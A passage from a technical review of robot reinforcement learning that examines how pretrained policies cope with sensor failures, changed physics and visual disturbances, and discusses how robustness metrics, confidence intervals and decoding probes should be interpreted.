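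Agarwal and colleagues also describe the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as 1. A score above the target counts as a gap of zero, so HalfCheetah's 1.048 can't make up for a failure on Walker2d. Calculated from the four robots' average sensor scores, the gap is 0.59 for the plain network and 0.30 for the best pretrained models. The true gaps are probably larger, because averaging over sensors first lets scores above the target offset scores below it.

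Boige and colleagues estimate their uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. For each robot, they draw five runs at random from the five available, allowing repeats, and then recalculate the overall score. They repeat this many times and take the range of the middle 95% of scores as the confidence interval. Because every draw includes all four robots, the interval reflects chance variation between training runs on these robots and can't be used to predict whether a fifth robot would give a similar result. Five runs also allow only 126 different samples per robot, so the interval is fairly rough.

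The errors in the two tables don't quite agree. For the plain network under sensor failure, the four robots' errors are between 0.003 and 0.005. If they are independent, the error of the average should be about 0.002, but the reported figure is 0.02. One possible reason is that each robot's error treats all 256 episodes as independent, although chance differences in training affect every episode of the same policy. The errors for individual robots would then be too small, and the Walker2d difference between 43% and 46% would be even weaker evidence than it seems. The 0.14 gain from pretraining under sensor failure is large compared with errors of 0.02, but the 0.01 gain in altered gravity is smaller than those errors.

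### Absolute and relative measures

Brandt and colleagues' benchmark for virtual sensors addresses the general problem of whether to judge a policy by its score under an alteration or by its retained share. Their measures are based on error, so lower is better. The absolute measure is the average error over all faults, affected sensors and levels of severity. The relative measure, used for the multipliers quoted earlier, divides the absolute measure by the model's error with working sensors. A third measure divides the absolute measure by the error from always guessing the mean of the training data.

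The best model can differ between measures. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, has the lowest error with working sensors on six of the nine datasets, but its average relative error under faults is the worst of the nine models, at 2.11. PatchTSMixer, which processes each time series in short segments, has the worst average error with working sensors but a relative error of only 1.40. The table compares these models on two datasets. The last column uses guessing as the reference, so a value above 1 means the model does worse than guessing.

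| Dataset and model | Error, working sensors | Average error with faults | Relative to own error | Relative to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.3 | 2.19 | 0.23 |
| Heart rate, PatchTSMixer | 9.3 | 10.3 | 1.10 | 0.45 |
| Tyre temperature, ModernTCN | 2.4 | 11.4 | 4.84 | 1.38 |
| Tyre temperature, PatchTSMixer | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.04 | 0.96 |

For heart rate, PatchTSMixer does better than ModernTCN on the relative measure, even though its error with faults is almost twice as large. Guessing gives an error of about 23 beats per minute. ModernTCN's error can grow more than ninefold before it reaches that level, while PatchTSMixer's can grow only about two and a half times. PatchTSMixer therefore has little accuracy to lose. Similarly, a robot that lies motionless with or without a working sensor retains 100% of its score.

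For tyre temperature, PatchTSMixer does better on both kinds of measure. ModernTCN is better when the sensors work, but with faults it is on average worse than guessing. The retained shares for Walker2d are more like the heart rate results, since the pretrained model loses a slightly larger share but still ends up well ahead.

An average over many faults can also hide a single severe one, so Brandt and colleagues add a worst-case measure. They raise the severity of each fault in 20 steps and record the first step at which any fault in any sensor makes the model no better than guessing. On the heart rate data, PatchTSMixer reaches this point at the first step, although its average error rises by only 10%. XGBoost, the ensemble of decision trees, reaches it only at half the maximum severity. Every model they tested reaches this point on at least one dataset.

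A gravity test could use the same idea, but with a robot whose motors are off as the baseline instead of guessing. Researchers would weaken or strengthen gravity in small steps and record the first value at which the tested policy does no better than that baseline. These values might differ clearly between the pretrained and untrained transformers, even though their PASTA averages are almost equal.

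## Tests on policies that use cameras, touch and force

Each of the Hopper's 11 sensors supplies one number per time step. A 64 × 64 pixel colour camera supplies 12,288, and a robot arm may combine it with joint sensors and a force sensor at the wrist. If the camera fails, the policy loses the position of every object at once. But the sensors overlap, since the image also shows roughly where the arm is and whether it touches anything. When a robot handles objects, the physics can also change outside its body, for example if a cube is heavier or a drawer is stiffer. Researchers usually score these robots by success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, so almost finishing scores the same as never moving.

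### Hiding whole sensors during pretraining

*Self-Supervised Multisensory Pretraining for Contact-Rich Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Krohn, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applies masked prediction to entire sensors. The method, MultiSensory Dynamic Pretraining, is for a robot arm with a camera, joint sensors and a wrist force-torque sensor, which measures pushing and twisting forces. Each sensor's readings become one or more tokens. Pretraining hides 70% of the tokens at random, a small transformer processes the rest, and a decoder reconstructs all the sensors' readings for either the current or the next time step. To reconstruct a hidden force reading, for example, the network has to find signs of contact in the image.

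The camera produces many tokens, so part of the image always remains. The other sensors appear to have one token each. If so, pretraining hides the whole force sensor in about 70% of the examples, and hides the force and joint sensors together in about half of them (0.7² = 0.49). The network also gets no history apart from four force readings at a time, so it can't copy a hidden joint angle from the previous step. This masking is much closer to a real sensor failure than C-BERT's pretraining in the PASTA study, which almost never hides a reading for the whole window.

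Krohn and colleagues pretrain on 30,000 random samples from each simulated task, freeze the encoder, and train a policy on top of it by reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps. They add noise to the images in a task where the arm inserts a peg into a hole, vary the cube's mass and centre of mass in a task where it pushes a cube to a target, and vary the friction of the slide in a task where it gently closes a drawer. These variations are present throughout training, so the scores measure how well a policy learns under varied conditions, not how it reacts to conditions it hasn't seen.

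The method learned faster than three other ways of combining the sensors, and it solved the peg task about 80% of the time after 200,000 steps. Results on the drawer, the only friction test, were unclear because the simulated drawer sometimes moved abruptly on contact. Krohn and colleagues also pretrained the three competing networks, but without masking. They did not include a network with an untrained backbone, so the comparison offers evidence about which pretraining works better, but not about whether pretraining helps.

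A force sensor can measure an effect of mass directly. Pushing a cube across a table at constant speed takes a force of μmg, so if the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, a 0.5 kg cube takes about 2.5 newtons and a 1 kg cube takes 4.9. But policies without the force sensor also solved the cube task almost every time. Using all the sensors mainly made the robot faster, by 30% compared with the camera alone. A policy that can locate the cube can keep pushing until the cube reaches the target, so it can tolerate the change in mass without estimating it.

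Krohn and colleagues also pretrained encoders with several sensors and then trained policies that used only the camera. On the peg task, these policies did better than one whose encoder had learned from images alone, so the image representation can evidently retain something learned from the other sensors. However, these policies could adapt to camera-only input throughout training, whereas a policy that loses a sensor after training has had no chance to adapt.

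The only tests with changes unseen in training took place on a real arm, with 20 attempts at the peg task for each change. The arm's controller acts like a spring that pulls the gripper towards a target position. Changing the spring's stiffness changes the dynamics: lowering it from 2,000 to 1,500 gives 25% less force at a given distance from the target, and raising it to 2,500 gives 25% more. The arm succeeded 18 times with the lower stiffness and all 20 times with the higher. It also succeeded every time under three kinds of altered lighting, 19 times with the camera partly blocked, and 16 times when external forces disturbed it.

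Krohn and colleagues didn't report scores for any other method under these changes, so they can't attribute the results to pretraining. Twenty attempts is also a small sample, since a policy that succeeds 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

### Unplugging a touch sensor with a warning

In *RAPID*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) physically unplug a sensor while the robot is working. Their gripper has a wrist camera and a touch-sensitive fingertip. It has to pick up two blocks that look identical to the camera but have different textures on their sides, then put the block with triangles on the left and the one with hexagons at the front. When the touch sensor is unplugged, the computer's USB system detects the disconnection, and the software gives the policy an updated list of the sensors present. The policy then replaces the missing sensor's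 features with zeros. Training prepared the policy for this by dropping each sensor with a probability of 0.3, though never both at once.

| Touch sensor | Correct placements out of 25 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Connected throughout | 23 | 0.92 |
| Absent from the start | 13 | 0.52 |
| Unplugged during the attempt | 14 | 0.56 |
| Unplugged and plugged back in | 21 | 0.84 |

A robot that can't tell the blocks apart should still be right about half the time, so the floor is 0.5. The policy's score fell from 0.92 to 0.56, so it keeps (0.56 − 0.5)/(0.92 − 0.5), or 14%, of its advantage over guessing. The remaining margin of 0.06 is a difference of only one or two blocks. Without subtracting the floor, the retained share would be 61%.

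No form of pretraining could have prevented this loss, because the camera doesn't capture the texture. An oracle policy trained with only the camera would also have to guess. Removing a sensor tests a policy's ability to compensate only if the remaining sensors or the policy's memory can provide the information the task requires.

Yin and colleagues' system lets the robot keep working when a sensor is unplugged. When the same policy used a fixed list of sensors, it crashed whenever they unplugged one during an attempt. But the system detects only physical disconnection, so if a touch sensor gets stuck at one reading or returns noise, the policy would still treat its readings as valid.

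### Finding a faulty sensor without a warning

If the hardware doesn't signal a fault, the robot has to detect it from the sensor readings. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) does this with DreamerV3, a well-known world model, which is a network that learns to predict how its environment changes. At each step, DreamerV3 computes two probability distributions over z, a compact description of the current situation. The first, p(z | h), uses only the history h. The second, q(z | h, x), also uses the current readings x. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, Σ q ln(q/p), which is zero if the readings leave the prediction unchanged.

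Suppose the history implies a 90% probability that the road ahead is clear. If the camera image leaves the probability at 90%, the surprise is zero. If the image lowers it to 10%, the surprise is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76.

The method first computes the surprise from each sensor separately. It then blanks the sensors one after another, starting with the most surprising, and chooses the version of the readings with the lowest surprise. With n sensors, this takes about 2n evaluations instead of the 2ⁿ needed to try every combination, or 14 instead of 128 for seven sensors. The driving scores usually came close to those of the exhaustive search.

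Zollicoffer and colleagues tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with seven sensors that include a front camera, a laser scanner and several views of the road from above. They corrupted up to five sensors with random noise, glare, sudden changes in brightness and contrast, or delayed images. The agent received no warning, and at least one sensor always stayed intact. Training had not included these faults, but it had blanked a random number of sensors in each example, with every number from none to all but one equally likely. If this applied to all seven sensors, one example in seven had none blanked, a far larger share than in the version of sensor dropout described earlier. The selection step replaces a faulty sensor's readings with a blank, which the agent has already seen in training.

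The comparison covered 72 combinations of driving task, type of fault and number of failed sensors. An ordinary DreamerV3 agent did worst, and its reward often fell to around zero or below as more sensors failed. An agent trained with sensor dropout, but without a way to choose which sensors to blank, was still vulnerable to glare and delays. The surprise method generally kept the highest reward. When the fault was Gaussian noise, it did about as well as an agent trained on images with that noise. Delayed images hurt every agent, probably because an old image of the road can look normal.

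The favourable results may depend on how much the sensors overlap. Several overhead views show the same road and vehicles, so one intact view could contain most of what the policy needs. Every agent also learned its world model from the driving environment, so the comparison can't show whether earlier pretraining would help.

A more basic problem is that low surprise doesn't imply accuracy. A sensor that provides no information can't conflict with the model's prediction, so relying on it may produce very little surprise. A pedestrian who steps into the road is surprising but real. Blanking one sensor won't remove that surprise if several detect the pedestrian, but if only one does, the method might discard its most important reading.

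With a single sensor, the agent can't switch to another, so it ignores suspicious images and relies on its own predictions until a credible image arrives. In one experiment, Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted three-quarters of the images and compared two ways of detecting them. A classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise earned an average reward of 572 under Gaussian noise but −578 under glare. Detection based on surprise earned 242 under Gaussian noise and 100 under glare. Standard deviations ranged from 131 to 634, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the classifier's failure under glare is a clear example of a protection that works only for the fault it was trained on.

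### What a policy can do without its sensors

*PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) tests a policy whose sensor readings never go directly into the network that produces actions. The policy has only 0.68 million trainable parameters and no pretraining on robot data. It controls a simulated arm in LIBERO, a benchmark in which robots follow written instructions to move household objects. Three of the benchmark's suites have short tasks that vary in where the objects are (Spatial), what the robot has to achieve (Goal) or which object it has to handle (Object). A fourth suite, Long, has longer tasks.

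The network predicts what its joint sensors and two cameras should report, and compares these predictions with the actual readings from the last 40 steps. The total error, E, is the sum of the camera error, the joint error and a penalty for departing from the network's own expectations. The network makes ten small adjustments to its internal variables to reduce E, and then produces an action. Testers can therefore disconnect the cameras without retraining the network by giving the camera error a weight of zero, or disconnect all the sensors by skipping the adjustments.

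In a second kind of test, Sawada and Kasahara replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of one sensor channel's readings in the 40-step window with readings from an unrelated episode. The network received no sign that the replacement readings were wrong. The table shows how many percentage points the policy's success rate fell, averaged over seven training runs.

| Change after training | Spatial | Goal | Object |
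|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras disconnected | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Joint sensors disconnected | 2.8 | 1.4 | 14.2 |
| All sensors disconnected | 6.4 | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| Half of the camera readings swapped | under 5 | under 5 | under 5 |
| A quarter of the joint readings swapped | 5.7 | 4.4 | 49.7 |

The most important result is that with all its sensors disconnected, the policy succeeded in 74% to 79% of attempts on the three short suites, which is 87% to 92% of its normal score. It had only the instruction and the movements it had learned, and presumably the objects' positions varied so little that these were usually enough. On the Long suite, its success rate fell from 40.6% to 28.0%, or 69% of its normal score.

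A high score after a camera failure on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the policy can compensate. On Spatial, all the sensors together add only 6.4 points to the score, and disconnecting the cameras removes 3.5 of them. Researchers who test other policies on LIBERO could use a policy without sensors as a lower baseline, much as a motionless Hopper provides one in the gravity test.

On the Object suite, swapping a quarter of the joint readings (about 10 of the 40 in the window) with readings from another episode lowers success from about 90% to about 40%. The swapped readings probably shift the policy's internal variables towards the movement in the other episode, so it acts as if the arm were somewhere else. The same policy reaches 78% with no joint sensors, so if it could detect the fault and disconnect them, it would lose 14.2 points instead of 49.7. This supports the earlier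 suggestion to test a policy both with and without a marker for the missing sensor.

Sawada and Kasahara also compared their policy, PredVLA, with a transformer and a recurrent network of about the same size. With working sensors, PredVLA averaged 75% across the four suites, the transformer 20% and the recurrent network 10%. But the researchers report the swapping test only for PredVLA, so the results don't show that its design is more robust than the other two. They also warn that the test corrupts sensor readings without changing the physical environment, and that it shouldn't count as evidence of general robustness.

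### Changes of scenery

Many tests of camera-based policies change how the scene looks but leave the sensors working and the physics unchanged. LIBERO-Plus, a widely used benchmark of this kind, adds seven types of disturbance to the LIBERO tasks: changes to the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the layout of the objects, and noise in the image. Only the image noise resembles a sensor fault. None of the seven disconnects a camera or the joint sensors, or changes an object's mass or friction.

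*Beyond Future Prediction* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates, in percent, on both benchmarks for several pretrained policies. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which starts from a network pretrained on images and text and learns to produce robot actions. The other three policies in the table start from networks pretrained to generate images or video. The NowWAM scores are for the main version of Wang and colleagues' own model.

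| Test | π0.5 | Fast-WAM | ImageWAM | NowWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Camera viewpoint | 78.4 | 15.5 | 77.7 | 88.6 |
| Robot's starting posture | 73.6 | 43.4 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Instruction | 80.8 | 67.1 | 89.9 | 87.5 |
| Lighting | 96.2 | 79.3 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Background | 94.1 | 52.4 | 86.0 | 93.0 |
| Image noise | 89.0 | 39.3 | 95.2 | 97.4 |
| Layout | 84.5 | 60.0 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
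| All of LIBERO-Plus | 84.4 | 49.5 | 81.6 | 87.7 |

The four models are within 1.5 points of each other on the standard tasks, but up to 38 points apart on the disturbed ones. Fast-WAM, for example, succeeds in only 15.5% of attempts when the camera's viewpoint changes, so pretraining on a large amount of visual data doesn't guarantee robustness even to changes in appearance. The models also differ in architecture and training method, so we can't tell from the table which of these differences matters. *SWAM* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 88.1% in clean scenes to 61.6% in randomised ones for a model pretrained on about 47,000 hours of video and robot recordings.

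Changing the arm's starting posture is particularly hard for three of the four models in the table. π0, an older vision-language-action model, scored only 6.0%. This fits the PredVLA result, since a policy that mostly replays a learned movement will miss the object if the arm starts somewhere else. Changing the starting posture may therefore be a better test of whether a policy uses its sensors than changing the lighting.

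### Pretrained and untrained networks in unfamiliar scenes

Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on pretraining. They used the same architecture and robot demonstrations throughout, but started some policies from the weights of a pretrained image generator and others from random weights. They trained some policies only to predict actions, and others to also generate an image from a noisy version of it. The table shows the success rates on a fixed set of 1,923 disturbed episodes from LIBERO-Plus.

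| Training task | Random initial weights | Pretrained weights | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and images | 58.14 | 83.05 | 24.91 |
| Actions only | 50.55 | 75.81 | 25.26 |

The experiment has the same purpose as PASTA's untrained-backbone control, but it varies pretraining and the training task independently. Pretraining adds about 25 points with either training task, and the image task adds about 7 points with either set of weights, so the two benefits hardly depend on each other. With 1,923 episodes, chance variation between episodes changes each score by only about 1 point. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, but that variation would have to be very large to explain a 25-point gap.

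These policies' scores without disturbances aren't reported, so it's unclear, as with PASTA's untrained transformer, how much of the gain is robustness. NowWAM and ImageWAM both reach 98.4% on standard LIBERO. If the pretrained policy in the first row does too, it retains 83.05/98.4, or 84%, of its normal score under disturbances. The policy with random initial weights, which scores 58.14% under disturbances, would retain the same share if it scored 69% on the standard tasks. The 58.14% also isn't broken down by type of disturbance, so it's unclear whether pretraining helps more with, for example, a new camera angle than a new instruction.

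Many robot policies learn to generate future images, on the theory that this teaches them how the world changes. Wang and colleagues also tested this theory by comparing policies trained to generate future images with one trained to generate past images. The policies scored 82.9% when the image was 16 steps ahead, 83.7% when it was 32 steps ahead, and 83.8% when it was 16 steps back, so predicting the future had no advantage. This result applies to unfamiliar scenes. The direction of time might matter more under changed physics, where a policy has to deal with different movements as well as different images.

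NowWAM does not use the second image. During training, it mixes noise into the current camera image z, giving (1 − σ)z + σε, where ε is random noise and σ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to recover the difference ε − z and to choose an action from the same noisy image. As in masked prediction, it has to reconstruct the original from a damaged input. After training, the policy uses only clean images. It succeeded in 83.5% of the episodes when σ varied over the full range during training, compared with 77.5% when training used only clean images and 78.7% when training used noisy images but the network didn't have to recover anything. Adding noise to the training images therefore doesn't account for the improvement by itself.

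Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study pretrained vision in DreamerV3. The only earlier study found that pretrained encoders made no difference to learning speed and generalised worse than an encoder trained from scratch. But its training covered 80% of the variations in colour and position, and its test used the remaining 20%. Jones and colleagues argue that a robot will also encounter changes in properties that stayed fixed during training. They call these changes hard shifts.

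Jones and colleagues replaced DreamerV3's image encoder with DINOv2 or CLIP, two networks pretrained on large image collections. They froze the pretrained weights, fine-tuned the last quarter of the layers, or fine-tuned all of them. In one task, a robot arm picks up objects from a table. The easy test uses unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar positions, and the hard test also replaces the light wooden table with a darker one. In the other task, a car that learned to drive in clear weather must drive in fog, rain or darkness.

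Pretrained encoders again did not clearly speed up learning, but they did much better than the encoder trained from scratch when the shifts were severe. This is compatible with the earlier negative result, because an encoder trained from scratch can learn to handle the test's variation if training covers the same kind. But when the table never changes colour in training, nothing trains the encoder to ignore colour, whereas a network pretrained on millions of images has been trained on many kinds of surface.

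The comparison isolates the effect of pretraining less cleanly than Wang and colleagues' does. The encoder trained from scratch has 5.1 million parameters, while DINOv2 has 21 million and CLIP has 88 million. The pretrained encoders also receive higher-resolution images, at 224 × 224 pixels instead of 128 × 128. Jones and colleagues also trained each kind of agent only three times per task. The agent with a frozen CLIP encoder drove clearly worse than all the others during training, so pretraining alone isn't enough for good driving. CLIP's output may not describe where things are precisely enough for a road with 40 other vehicles.

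Fine-tuning only the last quarter of the layers gave the highest average performance under the most extreme shifts. Jones and colleagues also found that agents tended to generalise better when their encoders retained more of what they learned in pretraining. Researchers could check for the same pattern by repeating PASTA's sensor test with frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned transformers and measuring how well each can still fill in a masked reading.

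## What these tests can show about generalisation

Suppose a Hopper policy keeps 90% of its score when its height sensor fails. It is tempting to conclude that its pretrained representation generalises, but that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The policy kept most of its score after the change.
2. A policy that couldn't cope with the change would have lost much more.
3. The policy coped by using something that the representation gained in pretraining.
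4. The same thing would work under changes that nobody has tested.

The test measures only whether a policy keeps its score. In PASTA, scores held up much better under sensor failure than in altered gravity. But a policy can keep its score for several reasons, some unrelated to its representation.

### Why a score might hold up

The simplest explanation for a policy that still works after a sensor fails is that it never used that sensor. In that case, its torques should barely change, whatever value replaces the reading. Researchers can check this on recordings, without running the robot, by swapping in that sensor's readings from another episode and measuring how much the torques change.

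*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested ACT, a policy that learns from demonstrations, on simulated robot arms. ACT's success rate barely changed when the written instruction was deleted, replaced with random words or swapped for the instruction for a different task. A policy that follows instructions should attempt the other task after such a swap, so ACT had probably learned to identify the task from the objects in view.

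If two sensors provide overlapping information, losing both should lower the score much more than the two separate losses added together. Suppose switching off the Hopper's height sensor lowers its score by 5 points out of 100, switching off its vertical velocity sensor also lowers it by 5, and switching off both lowers it by 60. The extra 50-point drop suggests that the policy was using each reading to compensate for the loss of the other. If the policy had never used the height, losing both would lower the score by only 5. The Hopper's 11 sensors form 55 pairs, so testing every pair for 256 episodes in each of five training runs takes 70,400 episodes. Two unrelated errors can also combine to tip the robot over, so researchers should compare pairs that overlap physically with pairs that don't.

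A policy can also use past readings to make up for a failed sensor. To test this, researchers can shuffle the earlier time steps in the transformer's window and leave the current one in place. Shuffled windows are unfamiliar to the policy and can lower its score even when the sensor works, so researchers need to run the test both with and without the sensor failure. If shuffling lowers the score by 5 points when the sensor works and by 40 when it doesn't, the policy was probably using the order of past readings to compensate.

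A policy may also cope with a test because its training included something similar. In an experiment in *HyperSim* (2026), a person abruptly disturbed the target object while a robot was working. The pretrained policy π0 succeeded in 60% of attempts if its later training included simulated disturbances, and in 25% if it didn't. Robustness of this kind should fade as the test becomes less like the training. In PASTA, the most likely source of such robustness is C-BERT's use of random tokens. If pretraining without them removed most of the 0.14 gain under sensor failure, then pretraining would have helped mainly by giving the policy practice with wrong readings, rather than a general model of how the robot moves.

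When the physics changes, a policy may tolerate the change through feedback, or it may infer the new physics and adjust. A policy that infers gravity should do badly at the start of an episode, improve as it gathers evidence, and get worse again if researchers erase its memory. Erasing the memory shouldn't affect a policy that relies only on feedback from its current readings, but feedback can also use memory. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) finds that fully trained recurrent policies settle into repeating cycles of internal activity, which withstand outside disturbances. Erasing the memory of such a policy would interrupt the cycle and might lower the score, even if the policy had never inferred gravity.

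It is easier to check whether a policy uses its estimate of the physics if it receives that estimate as a separate number. In *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017), a simulated Hopper runs on floors with friction coefficients between 0.3 and 1.0. One network estimates the friction from recent movements and passes the estimate to the policy. Researchers could replace the estimate with a false one and see whether the torques change. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) instead leaves the estimate implicit in a recurrent memory. Designers then don't have to choose in advance which physical parameters matter, but researchers can't run this simple check.

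### Decoding gravity from a representation

If the estimate is implicit, researchers can look for it in the representation. For PASTA, they would record a robot at several strengths of gravity, freeze the transformer, and train a small network, called a decoder, to predict gravity from the representation. They would then test the decoder on new episodes, including some at strengths of gravity it hasn't seen.

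*Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) applies this method to the recurrent memory of policies for a two-legged robot, using 40,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Policies trained under varied physics encoded the position of the pelvis's centre of mass much more accurately than policies trained under fixed physics. Varied training gave no such advantage for most other physical parameters. A policy may therefore infer the few parameters that matter for the robot's balance and tolerate changes in the rest.

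Repeating the measurement over time gives better evidence that a policy recognises a change. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) does this with a real robot handling bars whose centre of mass it can't see. The robot updates an internal estimate, or belief, after each attempt, and the paper decodes the centre of mass from this belief at the first, middle and last attempts. If the decoded value moves towards the true one, the robot is evidently learning from its attempts.

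A decoder can also fail because the recordings don't contain the information it needs. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) shows this with a simulated finger that pushes an object of unknown mass, drag and stiffness. While the object glides freely, its speed falls as e^(−γt), where γ is the drag coefficient, and a decoder can recover γ almost exactly from video alone. While the finger is touching the object, the decoder recovers γ less accurately, even when given the object's true position and speed. Similarly, the best time to look for gravity in the Hopper's representation is while the robot is in the air.

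Decoding gravity from PASTA's representation would count in favour of pretraining only if the decoder did worse on the untrained transformer. A decoder could calculate gravity from the vertical velocities in PASTA's window, and even the untrained transformer may preserve enough information about those velocities to allow this. In one robot task in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), a decoder located the gripper less accurately from features trained on the task (an error of 34 millimetres) than from those of a network trained on ordinary photographs (29 millimetres).

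The policy may also ignore information that a decoder can find. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines two pretrained robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, that often fail to go for the object named in their instructions, even though a linear decoder could identify that object almost perfectly from their internal representations. To test whether a policy uses its estimate of gravity, researchers would have to shift its internal representation in the direction the decoder associates with weaker gravity, while the robot runs in normal gravity. If the policy then pushes more gently, the estimate affects its behaviour.

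### Why a score might collapse

A failed test is just as ambiguous. The table lists four explanations, with a prediction and an experiment for each.

| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The physics makes the task infeasible | No policy does well | Train an oracle policy under the altered physics |
| The policy head is too weak | A better head succeeds with the same representation | Freeze the network and train a larger head on recordings of the altered condition |
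| Fine-tuning overwrote the representation | A decoder finds the information before fine-tuning but not after | Train decoders on both sets of weights |
| The representation never had the information | Decoders find it in the raw inputs but not in the pretrained representation | Train decoders on the inputs and on the representation |

Physical limits affect real robots too. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), a four-legged ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 3 in reality. Its battery couldn't supply enough current for it to run faster, so a better representation would not have closed that gap.

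If a new head succeeds after training on the altered condition, the representation contains enough information, but a head trained only in normal conditions might not have been able to learn to use it. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) suggests using one decoder to predict the robot's physical state from the frozen representation and another to predict the action that the recorded policy took. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the representation contains the physical facts but not in a form that makes the right action easy to compute.

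*Encoded but Not in Control* found that the named object was as easy to decode after fine-tuning as before. In this case, fine-tuning had not overwritten the information, so the fault must lie in how the policies used it.

A pretrained network can also be missing information. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026), a network pretrained only to predict what happens next barely encoded the rotation of a robot's gripper. The correlation between decoded and true rotation was at most 0.11, compared with 0.98 for a network whose pretraining also included physical measurements. The researchers tried both linear and non-linear decoders, which matters because a linear decoder can miss information that is present. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, a linear decoder recovered a block's angle less accurately from the new model than from an older one, while a non-linear decoder recovered it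 more accurately.

### Between and beyond the test points

Even if a policy copes for the right reason, the tests cover only a few conditions. PASTA measures scores at five strengths of gravity, including normal, but these scores don't determine the ones in between. To put bounds on those, researchers have to assume a limit on how fast the score can change with gravity. Suppose a policy scores 0.9 in both normal and fourfold gravity, and its score can change by at most 0.5 each time gravity doubles. Its score in twofold gravity could still be as low as 0.4. Such a limit is also hard to justify for a robot that can fall, because a slight change in gravity can turn a near-fall into a fall.

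The sensor test is even sparser. It covers 11 of the 2,047 combinations in which the Hopper's 11 sensors can fail, and it uses only one fill value. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, concludes that learned policies are typically robust only within the range of conditions used in training.

All four PASTA robots also appeared in pretraining, and the shared model has no token to identify a fifth robot. Even if the four were a random sample of robots and pretraining helped on all of them, it might still help on only half of all robots, since four successes in a row would then occur 6% of the time. Every test also runs in the same simulator, Brax, so a policy that exploits an error in how Brax computes contact with the ground can keep that advantage throughout.

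### The case for controlled tests

Because these tests are narrow, they can also help identify the causes of failures. A simulator can change one sensor reading or physical constant and keep everything else the same, including the robot's starting position. On a real robot, a worn joint may add friction, noise and heat at once, so it's hard to tell which caused a fall.

The tests are also quick to repeat in simulation. Morgan and colleagues can run 200 episodes for every combination of task and disturbance in less than half a day. At one minute per episode, a real Hopper would need almost ten days of continuous running to complete the 14,080 sensor-failure episodes for one method, and many of them would end in a fall.

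Comparing methods also requires less realism than predicting a score. To test whether masked prediction copes with a dead sensor better than next-token prediction, researchers need to disable the same sensor for both. An unrealistic simulator distorts the comparison only if it helps one method more than the other. But the ranking is much more useful if it also holds under other conditions.

### Simple measurements that predict robustness

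Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, ran the largest test of whether a property of the representation predicts robustness. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) They trained 240 image encoders that each compress a picture of a three-jointed robot finger and a cube into 10 numbers. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them to reach for the cube or push it.

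The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies were trained with only four of them. Policies that earned more reward in training also tended to earn more with the other four colours. This relationship disappeared with colours that were also new to the encoder, so a good score in normal conditions did not predict robustness to inputs unfamiliar to the encoder.

Error on a simple proxy task was a much better predictor of robustness. Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to predict the cube's position and other physical facts from the encoder's output. They trained it on images in some colours and measured its error on images in others. Encoders with a low error tended to produce policies that were robust to the same kind of change. The reaching task took about 1,000 times as much computing as the proxy task.

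The researchers then ran 960 of the policies on the real finger, without further training. The proxy score predicted success there too, especially when calculated from real images. They selected 50 policies with high proxy scores and tested them with green and blue cubes, and about 80% brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. Adding noise to the images during encoder training helped with new colours and on the real robot, so corrupted training data can help even when the corruption doesn't resemble the test conditions.

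These results concern changes in appearance. The policies received accurate joint angles and velocities throughout, and gravity stayed the same in simulation. But the method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could train a small network to predict the Hopper's height from PASTA's representation while all the sensors work, then measure its error when the height reading is set to zero. If this error predicted the robot's score with the height sensor disabled, researchers could compare representations without running every policy.

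In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) compared decoding with control success across nine pretrained image encoders. For each encoder, they measured how well a linear decoder could recover the full state of a simulated scene, including the objects' positions, shapes and materials and the robot's joint angles. They also trained policies on the same encoders in four simulated settings. The correlation between decoding score and success rate averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.87.

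Dong and colleagues also measure ranking errors. For each encoder, they find the largest difference in success rate between it and any encoder that the decoding score puts in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences. The average was 3.5 percentage points, compared with 8.9 when they ranked encoders by how accurately a trained policy predicted the expert's actions. Boige and colleagues, by contrast, describe competitive action prediction as "sufficient and indicative of strong downstream performance" in PASTA.

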